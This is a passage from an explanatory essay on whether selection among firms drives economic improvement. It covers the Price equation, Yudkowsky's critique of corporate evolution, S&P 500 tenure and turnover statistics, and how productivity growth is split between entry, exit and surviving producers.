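Even if the theory is right about deep change, a firm can improve a great deal without changing that deeply. A car maker can reduce defects every year for decades while keeping its mission, lines of authority, basic technology and customers. Structural inertia would matter most when an industry needs a different kind of firm, as when railways replaced coaches. It could also explain why incumbents miss revolutionary inventions, which Arrow's replacement effect does not explain well.

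### Routines as the thing inherited

In their 1982 book, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter proposed that firms inherit routines, which they treated as the counterpart of genes. A routine is a regular way of doing something, such as scheduling the ovens, training a new cashier, setting a price or deciding how much to spend on research. Staff learn routines by working in the firm, and much of what they learn never appears in a manual. Routines can therefore outlast the people who carry them out, which keeps a firm similar from one year to the next.

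In this theory, a routine can spread without anyone founding a new firm. A profitable company invests and expands, so a larger share of the industry's output comes from its routines. A supermarket chain that opens another store copies its ordering system, training and layout, probably better than a former manager who leaves to found a rival would. In productivity statistics, part of the resulting gain would count as reallocation from weaker firms to stronger ones.

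In Nelson and Winter's simulations, a firm keeps its current routines if it earns a satisfactory return. If it doesn't, it either searches for a better technique close to its own or copies one that other firms use. Nelson and Winter called their theory Lamarckian, after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, because firms pass on what they learn during their lives and because new variations appear when trouble prompts a search. The theory thus gives human purpose the role Penrose wanted it to have. The simulated economies roughly matched the growth of American output, capital and wages in the first half of the twentieth century, although no firm in them maximized profits. The simulations show that search and selection could produce this kind of growth, but they cannot explain where better techniques come from, because the modellers supplied those techniques.

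### The Price equation

Around 1970 George Price, an American working in London, published an equation that separates the effect of selection from everything else that changes an average:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*v*, *z*) + E(*v* Δ*z*)

Here *z* is a trait, such as a firm's productivity, and Δ*z̄* is the change in its average from one generation to the next. A firm's relative success, *v*, is the number of successors it leaves divided by the average number, and Δ*z* is the average trait of its successors minus its own. The first term, the covariance of success with the trait, measures selection. It is large if productive firms leave many more successors than unproductive ones, and zero if success is unrelated to productivity. The second term, often called the transmission term, is the average of Δ*z* across firms, weighted by relative success. It is negative if successors are on average less productive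 than their parents, and positive if they are more productive.

The equation measures a firm's success relative to other firms. If one bakery's advertising persuades a town to eat more bread, and every bakery grows by the same proportion, the advertising does not become more common. In an industry with a single permanent firm, the covariance is zero because there is no other firm to compare it with, so any change in productivity must come from the transmission term.

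Suppose three firms of equal size have productivities of 90, 100 and 110. The first closes without a successor, the second leaves one and the third leaves two, so their relative success is 0, 1 and 2. The average of success times productivity is (0 + 100 + 220) / 3, or 106.7. Subtracting the original average productivity of 100 gives a covariance of 6.7 points.

If successors copy their parents exactly, the transmission term is zero and the new average is 106.7. A founder who inherits nothing starts with a productivity of 100. If successors keep only half of their parent's distance from 100, the best firm's two successors start at 105, the transmission term is −3.3 and the average rises only to 103.3. If successors inherit nothing, they all start at 100, and the transmission term of −6.7 cancels the effect of selection.

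The differences grow over time. The table assumes that in every generation random variation spreads the firms ten points either side of their average and the same pattern of success repeats.

| Share of the parent's advantage inherited | Average after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 106.7 | 133.3 | 166.7 | None |
| Nine tenths | 106.0 | 124.6 | 139.1 | 160 |
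| Half | 103.3 | 106.5 | 106.7 | 106.7 |
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Selection is equally strong in every row. With half inheritance, progress soon stops because firms lose as much in each generation as selection adds. With nine-tenths inheritance, the industry can improve nine times as much before that happens.

### Yudkowsky's argument that corporations barely evolve

Yudkowsky argues in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that real companies inherit too little, over too few generations, for selection to build anything complicated. Much of a company's character comes from its leaders, and a chief executive cannot be copied into a spin-off. If a company hardly resembles its great-great-grandparent, selection more than about four generations back no longer affects it. DNA, by contrast, is copied with roughly one error per hundred million bases in each generation. A gene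 with a 3 percent advantage can therefore persist for the 768 generations that Yudkowsky calculates it needs to spread, and a later gene can then build on it. He thought that corporations had been through ten generations at most.

Yudkowsky accepts that bad companies go bankrupt, so the survivors are better on average. He compares companies to stars. Stars that burn out quickly are less likely to be visible in the night sky, but long-lived stars do not pass on their longevity, so nobody expects stars to develop elaborate mechanisms for burning longer.

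Yudkowsky also compares how much information bankruptcy and human design supply. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If half of all firms fail, a firm's survival supplies one bit, and if only one in a thousand succeeds, its success supplies about ten. He estimates that a company's complex features take hundreds of bits or more to specify. Bankruptcy can account for only a few of these bits, so human design must supply the rest.

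The comparison is convincing about where complicated things come from, since bankruptcies did not produce double-entry bookkeeping or the assembly line. It is less convincing about how much selection contributes to growth, because a few bits of information can contribute a lot if they settle which of several carefully designed methods an industry adopts. Human design also draws on earlier selection, as when a founder studies profitable companies before drawing up a plan and so uses information the market has already produced.

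### Copying between firms

The main reply to Yudkowsky is that a company can learn from firms other than its parent. Alchian had already identified imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, and added that imperfect imitators sometimes innovate by accident. Employees and suppliers carry methods from one firm to another, and patents and textbooks describe them publicly.

Suppose that successors in the three-firm example still keep only half of their parent's advantage, but take the other half of their methods from the current average firm instead of starting from a fixed 100. The average then rises by 3.3 points in every generation without limit, even though offspring resemble their parents no more closely than before. The starting point for newcomers rises with the industry, so they inherit much of its improvement through common knowledge rather than from their parents.

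Such copying may not work well in practice. One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that companies can copy a good idea without reproducing. Another replied that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, decades after its advocates began promoting it. The wide productivity gaps between plants in the same industry also suggest that copying is slow. Even in Silicon Valley, where management methods should be easy to borrow because staff move easily between companies and founders know what their neighbours are doing, companies that changed their employment model failed more often.

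A new firm can adopt another firm's model more easily than an existing firm can, because it has no established arrangements to disrupt. If deep changes are dangerous for existing organizations, new firms may be the least disruptive way to spread a method already known to be better. This benefit of entry is separate from Arrow's replacement effect and does not depend on entrants inventing anything.

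Another reply is that selection can matter without building complexity, sometimes in a single round. Suppose the productivity of a thousand start-ups follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of them will have a productivity of about 132 on average. If it keeps that productivity as it expands to serve the whole market, the industry's productivity rises by nearly a third, even though no firm has inherited anything from another. A second gain of that size is much harder to get by adding start-ups. With a million of them, the best would reach only about 149 on average. Further progress at the first round's pace would need new start-ups that begin from the winner's level.

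The philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025) treats natural selection as a matter of degree in *The Selfish Machine*, which sets out an argument developed with Simon Friederich about whether competition will make AI systems selfish. The argument starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, heritability, and survival and reproduction that depend on the varying traits. Many processes meet these conditions only loosely. Successful empires, for instance, spread by conquering their neighbours without producing identifiable offspring. Boudry also observes that products form lines of descent inside companies, as designers modify one model to make the next, and that some of these lines die out.

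Selection can therefore take place within a firm as well as between firms. A manager who tests ten recipes and keeps one is selecting deliberately, much as a dog breeder does, and statisticians will record the gain as the firm's own improvement. A large company with many products, stores and teams could in principle gain much of what an industry gains from competition, if it is willing to drop the weaker ones.

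### When improvements accumulate

Yudkowsky lists what evolution needs to produce complex adaptations unaided, including faithful copying over many generations and frequent births. An industry needs less because people design its new methods, but its firms must still differ in lasting ways, and their success must depend more on those differences than on luck. Conditions must also stay stable long enough for successful methods to remain useful, or selection will keep favouring firms suited to a market that no longer exists.

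Good methods then have to spread through the industry, whether because the firms that use them grow, other firms copy them, or new firms adopt them. The copies can be imperfect, as long as each generation starts roughly where the last one finished. Somebody must also keep inventing new methods, because selection removes the differences between firms as the better ones take over.

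## Survival records: whether leading firms are being replaced faster

Selection can improve an industry only if some firms lose ground to others. Many business writers believe that large companies now lose ground or disappear much faster than they did two generations ago. They usually cite the S&P 500, an index of 500 of the largest companies on American stock markets. A committee chooses the members, and the time a company spends in the index is called its index tenure.

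### From 61 years to 18

The best-known figures come from Innosight, a consulting firm that Clayton Christensen co-founded and that has published a new study every few years. The blog Value Investing World summarized the 2012 study, and Innosight itself summarized the 2016 study. Wladawsky-Berger (2020) quoted the 2018 study, and the consultancy Huron has the text of the 2021 study on its website.

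| Innosight study | Average tenure in the past | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 61 years in 1958, 25 in 1980, 18 in 2012 | 75 percent of the index replaced by 2027 |
| 2016 | 33 years in 1965, 20 in 1990 | 14 years by 2026; half the index replaced in ten years |
| 2018 | 33 years in 1964, 24 in 2016 | 12 years by 2027; half the index replaced in ten years |
| 2021 | 30 to 35 years in the late 1970s | 15 to 20 years during the 2020s |

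All four studies describe a decline, but their figures are inconsistent. Innosight put average tenure at 25 years for 1980 in one study and at 30 to 35 years for the late 1970s in another. The book *Creative Destruction*, by Sarah Kaplan and Richard Foster, a director of the consulting firm McKinsey, put the anticipated tenure in 1998 at only 10 years. Innosight's later estimates were 18 years for 2012 and 24 for 2016. Statista's *Average company lifespan on Standard and Poor's 500 Index* gives just over 21 years for 2020, so the estimates since 1998 do not show a collapse.

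The "average tenure" of 61 years in 1958 must be a projection from the rate at which companies were leaving the index. No company could have been in it that long, because even its 90-stock predecessor dated only from 1926. If the rate is steady, the average stay is the number of members divided by the number that leave each year, so 61 years corresponds to about eight departures a year and 18 years to about 28. 1958 is probably a misleading place to start, because the index had grown to 500 companies only in 1957, and a committee that has just chosen its members has little reason to replace them. Nearly two thirds of the fall from 61 years to 18 had already happened by the mid-1960s, long before personal computers or the internet could have caused it.

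The investment firm Apollo reused the figures in a 2026 chart titled *Average tenure of companies in the S&P 500 index keeps declining*, which plots 61, 33, 25, 20, 18 and 15 years. The 15 years, for 2026, matches the bottom of the range that Innosight forecast in 2021 and is not a measurement, but the chart's labels don't distinguish it from the earlier numbers. Apollo also left out the figure of 24 years for 2016, which would have interrupted the decline.

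### How the forecasts turned out

The periods covered by Innosight's forecasts are almost over. The forecasts were doubtful from the start, because some did not follow from Innosight's own figures. Innosight forecast that 75 percent of the index's 2012 members would be gone by 2027. An average tenure of 18 years means that about 5.6 percent of members leave each year, which would remove 57 percent of the 2012 members by then. Adding up 15 years of departures gives 83 percent, but that total includes companies that joined after 2012. In 2018 Innosight predicted that half the index would go within ten years "at the current churn rate". The 24-year tenure in the same study implies about 35 percent. The 2016 version of this prediction was consistent because it used the shorter tenure that Innosight expected in future, but that tenure was itself a forecast.

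The best check on Innosight's forecasts is a Goldman Sachs finding, quoted in Ro (2024), *The S&P 500 experiences a ton of turnover*, that 36 percent of the index's members changed over the average ten-year period since 1980. At that rate, about 180 of the companies that were members in 2016 would leave by 2026, compared with the 250 Innosight expected. About 245 of the companies that were members in 2012 would leave by 2027, compared with the 375 it expected.

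These are averages over several decades, not counts of the two groups of companies, so turnover could have been higher than usual after 2012. Huron's annual figures suggest otherwise. The index replaced 20 companies in 2018, 20 in 2019 and 18 in 2020. It would have to replace about 34 a year to lose half its members in ten years, and about 44 a year to lose three quarters in fifteen.

Turnover of 36 percent in ten years implies an average tenure of about 22 years, close to Innosight's estimates for 1980 and 2016 and Statista's for 2020. Tenure probably fell after the mid-1960s, when it was a little over 30 years, but since 1980 it has fluctuated without a clear trend.

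### Where the departing companies go

Writers often treat a company's time in the index as if it were the company's lifespan. *Why you will probably live longer than most big companies*, an article from the Swiss business school IMD, gives 61 and 18 years as the average "life-span" of companies in the index. It also restates the 2027 forecast as a prediction that 75 percent of them "will have disappeared".

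S&P objected to this reading in 2013, when Foster was using exits from the index to argue that company lifespans were getting shorter. According to S&P's Indexology Blog, about two-thirds of all exits came from mergers and acquisitions, and in most of those cases the buyer was in the index too. The acquired company's products, staff and sales then stayed in the index under another name. Sometimes the buyer wanted the company because its technology was good. Indexology Blog's *quarterly changes may not be constant* (2025) reports that around 70 percent of deletions since 1995 followed from corporate events such as mergers.

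If 20 companies leave in a year and 70 percent of them leave because of such events, only about six leave for other reasons, mainly because their market value has fallen too far. A member's risk of leaving through decline is then little more than 1 percent a year. Even this overstates how often companies fail, since Macy's and Kohl's both dropped out of the index during the pandemic but kept running department stores. On the other hand, some acquisitions rescue companies that would otherwise have failed, and a count of mergers does not separate these from purchases of thriving companies.

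Lists of the largest companies raise similar problems. Only 17 of the hundred largest companies on *Fortune*'s 1955 list were still in the top hundred in 2020, but Gary Smith and Jeffrey Funk point out in Mind Matters' *Destructing the Creative Destruction Myth* that the average age of the top hundred rose from 63 years to 100. The newcomers included MetLife, founded in 1868, and Goldman Sachs, founded in 1869. Smith and Funk attribute most of the turnover to mergers, foreign competition and the economy's shift from manufacturing to services. The number of manufacturing, mining and oil companies in the top hundred fell from 94 to 29.

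A change in *Fortune*'s rules complicates both sides of this argument. The magazine ranked only industrial companies until the mid-1990s, so the 1955 list contains no banks, insurers or retailers. MetLife, for example, joined the list because the magazine began counting insurers. The rule change therefore accounts for some of the apparent turnover and some of the rise in average age. The clearest sign of new technology is the increase in computer, internet and telecommunications companies from 6 to 17.

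### The death rate of public companies

Measuring how long companies last requires following obscure companies as well as famous ones. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) used S&P's Compustat database to follow 26,561 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in the database and as dead when it stopped, even if it stopped because another company had bought it. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 percent of deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8 percent. Most of the rest were recorded only as "other" or "unlisted", which may include more failures.

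Nearly 6,900 of the companies were already reporting sales in 1950 or were still doing so in 2009, so nobody knows their full lifespans. Leaving them out would make companies look shorter-lived than they are. Suppose a researcher watches three firms for ten years. One dies after two years, another after four, and the third is still alive at the end. The two dead firms lived three years on average. But all three firms lived a total of 16 years during the study, and two died, which is one death for every eight years of life. If the death rate is constant, eight years is the better estimate of the average lifespan.

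Daepp and colleagues made the same correction in several ways and reported the results as a half-life, the time it takes for half of a group of companies to die.

| Method | Half-life in years |
|---|---|
| Only companies that were born and died within the period | 7.0 |
| Deaths divided by total years lived, with survivors included | 11.9 |
| Two methods that do not assume a constant death rate | 10.5 and 10.8 |

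They concluded that a typical public company has a half-life of about ten years in every sector they examined. They also found that a company's chance of dying in the next year hardly depends on how long it has been in the database, so a company in its fortieth year there faces about the same risk as one in its tenth.

A death rate that stays constant with age is hard to reconcile with several theories. Older companies would die less often if companies steadily learned to survive, and more often if they became rigid with age. Selection alone should also make the death rate fall, because the weakest companies in any group tend to die first. A constant rate suggests either that the differences between companies do not last, or that each company's own risk rises with age and cancels the effect of selection, but the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

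The result is only approximate, however. Companies die less often in their first few years on the market, perhaps because they have just raised money from investors. In the curve that best fits the full data, about 7 percent of companies never die, so very old companies may be safer than a constant death rate implies. Daepp and colleagues calculated that at a death rate of 10 percent a year, 4,500 out of a hundred million companies would survive for a century and none for two. But several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for hundreds of years. The study also measures age from when a company first appeared in the database, so a railway founded in 1850 that first reported sales there in 1990 counts as newborn in 1990. This makes the study a weak test of whether old organizations become inert.

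BCG Henderson Institute's *Die Another Day* (2015) examines whether companies now die sooner than they used to, a question Daepp and colleagues did not set out to test. It covers 35,000 companies listed in the United States since 1950. The Fiscal Times' summary of its main results, *U.S. Companies Are Dying Faster Than Ever* (2015), reports that almost one in ten public companies now disappears each year, four times the rate in 1965, and that the risk of not lasting five years has risen from about one in 20 to one in three. Like Daepp and colleagues, BCG counted mergers as exits. It attributed the increase to the many small, young companies that joined the stock market between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, and it found that turnover among older companies levelled off in the 2000s. On this explanation, the increase reflects a change in the mix of listed companies and doesn't show that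 established leaders became easier to replace.

Old records can also create a false increase. Daepp and colleagues found almost no company deaths in Compustat before 1975, and every company already present in 1950 lasted at least 19 years. This is probably because the database's compilers filled in the early decades mainly with companies that had survived. When Daepp and colleagues reran their analysis on the years after 1975, they got similar half-lives, but the missing deaths would distort a comparison between the 1960s and the 2000s far more. If BCG's records have the same gap, part of the fourfold rise it found is an artefact.

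### Leaders that keep their places

The displacement rate is the chance that a leading firm loses its leading rank within a stated period. It shows more directly than the records above whether leading firms lose their lead to competitors. In *Declining Industrial Dynamism*, Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2020) estimated this rate for the four largest firms by sales in each American industry. They found that it rose for several decades after 1970 and then fell sharply after 2000.

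*How Big Companies Use Technology To Stifle Competition*, by the Boston University economist James Bessen, reports that the chance of a top-four firm dropping out of the top four within four years fell from over 20 percent to around 10. If those rates held indefinitely, a leader could expect to keep its place for about 18 years at the earlier rate and 38 at the later one. The decline varies between industries. Among banks, the four-year rate fell from 14.9 percent in the 1990s to 10.1 percent in the 2010s, according to Bessen's *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation* (2023). Michel, who reviewed the research for an American innovation-policy organization, adds that turnover among the top hundred firms fell back to levels last seen in the 1970s.

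These findings contradict the popular belief that disruption is accelerating. When Christensen published his book on disruption in 1997, leading firms were losing their positions increasingly often, but the trend reversed soon afterwards.

Bessen and his co-authors blame software that large firms develop for their own use. American firms outside the software industry spent $19 billion on such systems in 1985 and now spend over $240 billion a year. The top four firms in each industry have increased their spending eightfold since 2000, far more than the firms ranked just below them. Walmart's systems let it manage more than 100,000 different items in a store and restock quickly as demand changes. Bessen thinks such systems are hard to copy because they combine software with data, equipment and new ways of organizing work. A start-up with a better product may therefore be unable to grow. He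 reports that since 2000, firms have grown only half as fast as equally productive firms did in the 1980s and 1990s.

His main example is Nuance, a speech-recognition company whose technology Apple used in the first version of Siri. Nuance's sales grew by 27 percent a year for almost a decade, then stopped growing around 2014, when Apple, Amazon and Google were building their own systems. Amazon put more than 10,000 engineers to work on Alexa, over ten times Nuance's core research staff at its peak. Microsoft bought Nuance in 2021.

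Bessen, Denk and colleagues also checked several rival explanations in *Declining Industrial Disruption*. As displacement fell, the gap between leading and second-rank firms widened in software spending but not in acquisitions, research spending or lobbying. They describe the effect of software as apparently causal and large enough to account for most of the decline in displacement. But firms chose their own software spending, and well-managed leaders might both buy more software and hold their places for other reasons.

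In a 2020 study, the management researcher Bennett agrees that large firms have become more entrenched but disagrees about when and why. He measured how likely firms in the top ranks of performance, such as the Fortune 500, are to remain there the next year. That likelihood has risen steadily since the 1970s, with no period of greater disruption before 2000, and the growing importance of intangible assets such as intellectual property did not explain the rise. Competition among lower-ranked firms became fiercer, and Bennett suspects that new firms now threaten each other more than they threaten the leaders. The two studies define leadership differently, which may explain some of their disagreement about the decades before 2000, but both find that large firms have become more entrenched since then.

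Keeping a lead is also different from gaining control of a market. ITIF's *No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism* (2024) puts the average combined market share of the four largest firms in an American industry at 34.3 percent in 2002 and 35.3 percent in 2017. ITIF, a think tank, uses the Census Bureau's narrowest industry definitions, reasoning that a sofa shop does not compete with an electronics shop. Bessen reports somewhat larger increases since the 1980s. But the displacement rate can halve without any change in concentration, because the top four firms can together hold a third of the market whether they remain the same for decades or are often replaced.

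### Fewer new firms

Entry has also slowed. According to Census Bureau figures in *America Must Rediscover Its Dynamism* (Peters 2024), new firms fell from 13 percent of all American firms in 1980 to 8 percent in 2018, and the average firm grew from 20 employees to 24. If the number of firms were constant, as many would close each year as open, and the fall in entry would mean that the average lifespan rose from about eight years to about twelve. The number of firms is not constant, so this is only a guide, but it conflicts with the idea that businesses in general are closing at a younger age.

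Records of start-ups suggest the same. *On the Mortality of Companies* compares the survival of businesses that opened between 1947 and 1954 with that of yearly groups from 1994 onwards, each of more than 500,000 companies. The survival curves have a similar shape, but the earlier businesses disappeared faster.

The newest official figures cover establishments, not firms. The births that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted in the last quarter of 2025 equal about 14 percent of private establishments at an annual rate. This rate is not directly comparable with the earlier 8 percent, because many of the births are new branches of old firms, and quarterly figures can include a shop that opens in May and closes by Christmas, which an annual count misses. The Bureau's total therefore cannot show whether the long fall in firm entry has ended, or whether generative AI has made it easier to start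 a company.

### Turnover and improvement

American productivity growth has fallen since displacement and entry declined. Peters puts the growth of output per hour at 2.3 percent a year between 1947 and 2005 and 1.3 percent after that. This fits the view that turnover drives growth, but the earlier decades do not fit it well. By his account, productivity grew by 3 to 3.5 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s and by only about 2 percent in the 1980s, when displacement was rising, according to Bessen and colleagues. Productivity growth and displacement were both high in the late 1990s. With so few swings to compare, their shared decline after 2000 could easily be a coincidence, or slower innovation could have reduced both.

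A low displacement rate has at least two possible explanations, with opposite implications for growth. Leading firms may keep their places because they improve faster than their rivals, or because their rivals cannot reach customers. ITIF favours the first explanation and cites a study in which labour productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year at the world's leading manufacturers between 2001 and 2013, against 0.6 percent at the rest. Bessen favours the second but accepts that proprietary systems have given customers more choice and better service. The case of speech recognition is also ambiguous, because Nuance failed to displace the large technology companies but those companies kept improving the product.

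Turnover figures can also miss very large changes. The ten biggest companies in the S&P 500 joined it 24 years ago on average, according to S&P Global. A typical one made up about half a percent of the index's value then and makes up about 5 percent now. Their growth after joining greatly changed which companies lead the economy but added nothing to the count of entries and exits. High turnover can be misleading too, because a jump in oil prices can lift several oil companies into the top ranks and push out several manufacturers without any of these companies getting better at its work.

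Walmart overtook Sears and Kmart in the 1990s and has led American general retailing ever since. A displacement record shows that Walmart took the lead and kept it, but not how much Walmart has improved since then. Measuring that improvement requires comparing its sales per worker, shop and warehouse over time.

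## Productivity accounting: how much growth comes from entry and exit

Walmart's sales per worker can rise because its existing stores improve, or because it opens good stores and closes poor ones. Since the early 1990s, economists have used census records that follow individual shops and factories over time to divide an industry's productivity growth between these sources. The division is arithmetic, so the parts add up to total growth whatever caused it. But economists have to choose what to compare new producers with, and that choice can greatly change the size of each part.

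### Five terms

*Aggregate Productivity Growth* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2001) sets out the method that many later researchers have used. It defines an industry's productivity, *P*, as the average of its producers' productivities, *p*, weighted by each producer's share, *s*, of the industry's output or employment. In the table below, 0 marks the start of a period, 1 the end, and Δ the change between them.

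The last column applies the method to an industry of three firms. Two of them, with 50 and 30 percent of the market, both start with a productivity of 100 and improve to 104 and 102. The third, with 20 percent of the market and a productivity of 80, closes. An entrant with a productivity of 110 takes over its market share. The industry's average productivity rises from 96 to 104.6.

| Term | Formula | Producers it covers | Points in the example |
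|---|---|---|---|
| Within | Sum of *s*₀ × Δ*p* | Survivors | 2.6 |
| Between | Sum of (*p*₀ − *P*₀) × Δ*s* | Survivors | 0 |
| Cross | Sum of Δ*p* × Δ*s* | Survivors | 0 |
| Entry | Sum of *s*₁ × (*p*₁ − *P*₀) | Entrants | 2.8 |
| Exit | Sum of *s*₀ × (*P*₀ − *p*₀) | Producers that close | 3.2 |
| Total | Δ*P* | All | 8.6 |

The within term is the survivors' improvement weighted by their original market shares, 0.5 × 4 plus 0.3 × 2, or 2.6 points. The entrant is 14 points above the industry's starting average and has a fifth of the market, so it adds 2.8 points. The firm that closed was 16 points below that average and also had a fifth of the market, so its exit adds 3.2. Net entry therefore accounts for 6.0 of the 8.6 points, or 70 percent.

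The between and cross terms, which measure reallocation among the survivors, are zero here because both survivors keep their market shares. If the first had grown from 50 to 60 percent of the market and the second had shrunk to 20 percent, the average would have risen by 8.8 points. The extra 0.2 points would be the cross term, which is positive when the firms that improve most also grow. The between term is positive when firms that were already more productive gain market share.

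The cross term can also be negative. Many American steel mills raised their output per hour by cutting jobs, and the average steelworker's plant shrank from 7,000 workers to 4,000 between 1980 and 1985. Labour productivity in the industry rose by about 30 percent between 1977 and 1987, and the within term accounted for 93 percent of the increase. Some new mills opened and some old ones closed, but many old mills installed new equipment and changed how they worked. Established producers can therefore make large improvements, at least when their survival is in doubt.

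### Comparing entrants with survivors

In 2015, Marc Melitz and Sašo Polanec proposed instead comparing entrants with survivors at the end of the period, and closing producers with the same survivors at the start. In the example, the survivors' average rises from 100 to 103.25. The entrant is 6.75 points above them at the end, so at a market share of one fifth it adds 1.35 points to the industry average. The firm that closed was 20 points below them at the start, so its exit adds 4.0 points. Under this method, net entry accounts for 5.35 points, or 62 percent of the industry's growth.

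The two results differ by 0.65 points, a fifth of the survivors' gain of 3.25. Foster and colleagues' method compares the entrant with the industry as it was at the start, so it attributes to entry progress that the survivors made too. If the entrant had opened at 103.25, level with the survivors, Foster and colleagues' method would still attribute 1.45 points to entry, while Melitz and Polanec's would attribute none.

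In the example the difference is small, because the entrant is much better than the survivors. In American manufacturing it is very large.

### American factories

Foster and colleagues followed the plants in the American Census of Manufactures. In the average industry, total factor productivity grew by 10.2 percent between 1977 and 1987, and net entry accounted for 26 percent of that growth. Net entry's share averaged 25 percent over the three five-year periods between 1977 and 1992.

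Much of this share would have arisen even if plants had opened and closed at random. Plants that closed during the decade had made 22 percent of manufacturing output at the start, and plants that opened made 21 percent at the end. If new plants had been as productive as the survivors, and the plants that closed had been of typical productivity, net entry would still have accounted for about a fifth of growth. Foster and colleagues emphasize that the actual share was higher because the plants that closed had been about 4 percent less productive than the survivors.

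The new plants, however, were no more productive than the surviving old ones. By 1987 the survivors were 10 percent more productive than they had been in 1977, and the new plants were 9 percent above the same 1977 level. When Melitz and Polanec's method is applied to these rounded averages, net entry accounts for only about 6 percent of the decade's growth, all of it from the closure of weak plants. The well-known figure of 25 percent is therefore poor evidence that newcomers outperform established producers. It mostly reflects how much of the industry was new in a decade when both old and new plants were becoming more productive.

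The contribution of survivors' own improvement (the within term) is harder to measure. It accounts for 48 percent of TFP growth in the original method, but 65 percent in a variant that uses each plant's average market share over the period. Measurement error may explain part of this gap. If a plant overstates its output in one year, it looks both bigger and more productive, which inflates the cross term and lowers the within term. Averaging the shares reduces this problem and leaves net entry's share of growth almost unchanged, at 25 percent.

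Net entry's percentage share of growth can mislead when total growth varies. Net entry accounted for 25 percent of TFP growth in 1977–82 (about 0.7 percentage points), 14 percent in 1982–87 (about 1.0 points) and 35 percent in 1987–92 (about 1.2 points). The share more than doubled between the last two periods mainly because total growth fell from 7.3 percent to 3.3 percent.

### How the length of the period matters

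The estimated share of productivity growth that comes from net entry depends on the length of the period over which economists measure the same factories. For 1977–87, the share is about 17 percent when they measure the two halves of the decade separately and 26 percent when they measure the whole decade in one step.

More plants open and close in ten years than in five, so entrants produce a larger share of the industry's output at the end of the longer period. A longer period also changes how economists classify the improvement of young plants. When a factory opens early in a ten-year period and keeps improving, economists who measure only the last five years count it as a survivor, and its progress in those years belongs to the within term. It is an entrant if they measure all ten years, and all of its progress then belongs to entry.

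Plants that opened between 1972 and 1977 and survived for another ten years started about 2 percent less productive than other surviving plants and ended about 2 percent more productive. Foster and colleagues attribute this gain to learning. They also found signs of selection, since the new plants that soon closed were usually less productive than those that lasted.

Net entry can account for a large share of growth over a long period even when factories also improve a great deal themselves. If growth were measured over a century, nearly every factory would have opened during that period, so nearly all growth would count as net entry, even if each factory had improved steadily throughout its life.

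### Shops and the firms that own them

Net entry accounts for much more of the growth in some services. Output per worker in American car repair rose by 2.4 percent between 1987 and 1992, and net entry contributed 2.7 points, more than the entire increase. New repair shops were 7 percent less productive than the surviving shops had been in 1987, but the shops that closed had been 16 percent less productive, so the gain from net entry came from the closures.

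Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2002), in *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*, found a similar result for American retailing as a whole, which had about 1.5 million establishments and nearly 20 million workers. They found that net entry accounted for virtually all of the growth in productivity, measured as inflation-adjusted sales per hour worked, between 1987 and 1997.

| Group of stores | Productivity (surviving stores in 1987 = 100) |
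|---|---|
| Surviving stores in 1997 | 101 |
| New stores of existing firms | 111 |
| New stores of new firms | 93 |
| Stores closed by surviving firms | 89 |
| Stores of firms that closed completely | 75 |

At the store level, this closely resembles an industry in which no store improves and all progress comes from replacement. But at the firm level, most of the gain from entry came from new stores that existing firms opened, while most of the gain from exit came from firms that closed completely. *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, a later version of the research by Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, gives a disproportionate role to large national chains, whose productive new stores displaced much less productive independent shops.

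Much of the apparent replacement was therefore chains improving themselves by opening new stores. Some of it happened entirely within firms, as chains closed old stores and opened new ones. About a fifth of the movement of jobs between stores, beyond what the sector's overall growth required, was between stores of the same firm.

*Productivity Dispersion and Structural Change in Retail Trade* (Smith, Blackwood and colleagues, 2024) extends the record to 2017 and separates new firms' stores from those of existing firms. The table gives the results in percentage points of growth over each decade.

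| Source of growth | 1987–1997 | 1997–2007 | 2007–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving stores | 3.7 | 13.4 | 5.2 |
| New stores of existing firms | 8.0 | 12.6 | 3.0 |
| New stores of new firms | 1.9 | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| Stores closed by surviving firms | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Stores of firms that closed completely | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Total | 18.6 | 31.8 | 12.0 |

In the first decade, the opening and closing of stores supplied 80 percent of growth, less than the earlier estimate, partly because Smith and colleagues used a newer definition of retailing. The opening and closing of firms supplied only 34 percent, and new firms alone only 10 percent. Economists would therefore attribute most of the growth to replacement if they counted stores, but to existing firms if they counted firms.

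Surviving stores contributed much more in the second decade, when retail productivity grew fastest. Those in national chains became 26 percent more productive on average. Smith and colleagues suggest that the chains were applying what they had learned during their earlier expansion. Established stores could evidently improve a lot, even though they had barely done so in the 1990s.

By the third decade, surviving stores had become the largest source of growth, at 43 percent, even though their contribution had fallen from 13.4 points to 5.2. They ranked first only because the contribution of new stores had fallen even further. Openings and closures together still supplied more than half of growth. New firms now slightly reduced growth because their stores were less productive than the industry had been in 2007.

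### Countries that grow quickly

Net entry seems to have contributed much more to productivity growth in Chinese manufacturing than in American manufacturing. Loren Brandt, Johannes Van Biesebroeck and Yifan Zhang found that it accounted for 72 percent of the growth in China, using a method that gives about 25 percent for the United States. Asturias, Hur and colleagues set out to explain the difference in *Firm Entry and Exit and Aggregate Growth* (2020).

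Part of the difference probably comes from the length of the period. In the Chinese records, the share is 41 percent over the three years from 1998 to 2001 and 62 percent over the six years from 2001 to 2007. Converted to five-year periods, both figures are between 54 and 58 percent, still about twice the American share.

Asturias and colleagues then analysed factories with at least ten workers in Chile and South Korea. Both countries grew quickly in the 1990s and more slowly later. Comparing the two periods within each country avoids many of the differences between countries and their statistics. The table gives net entry's share of manufacturing productivity growth by both methods.

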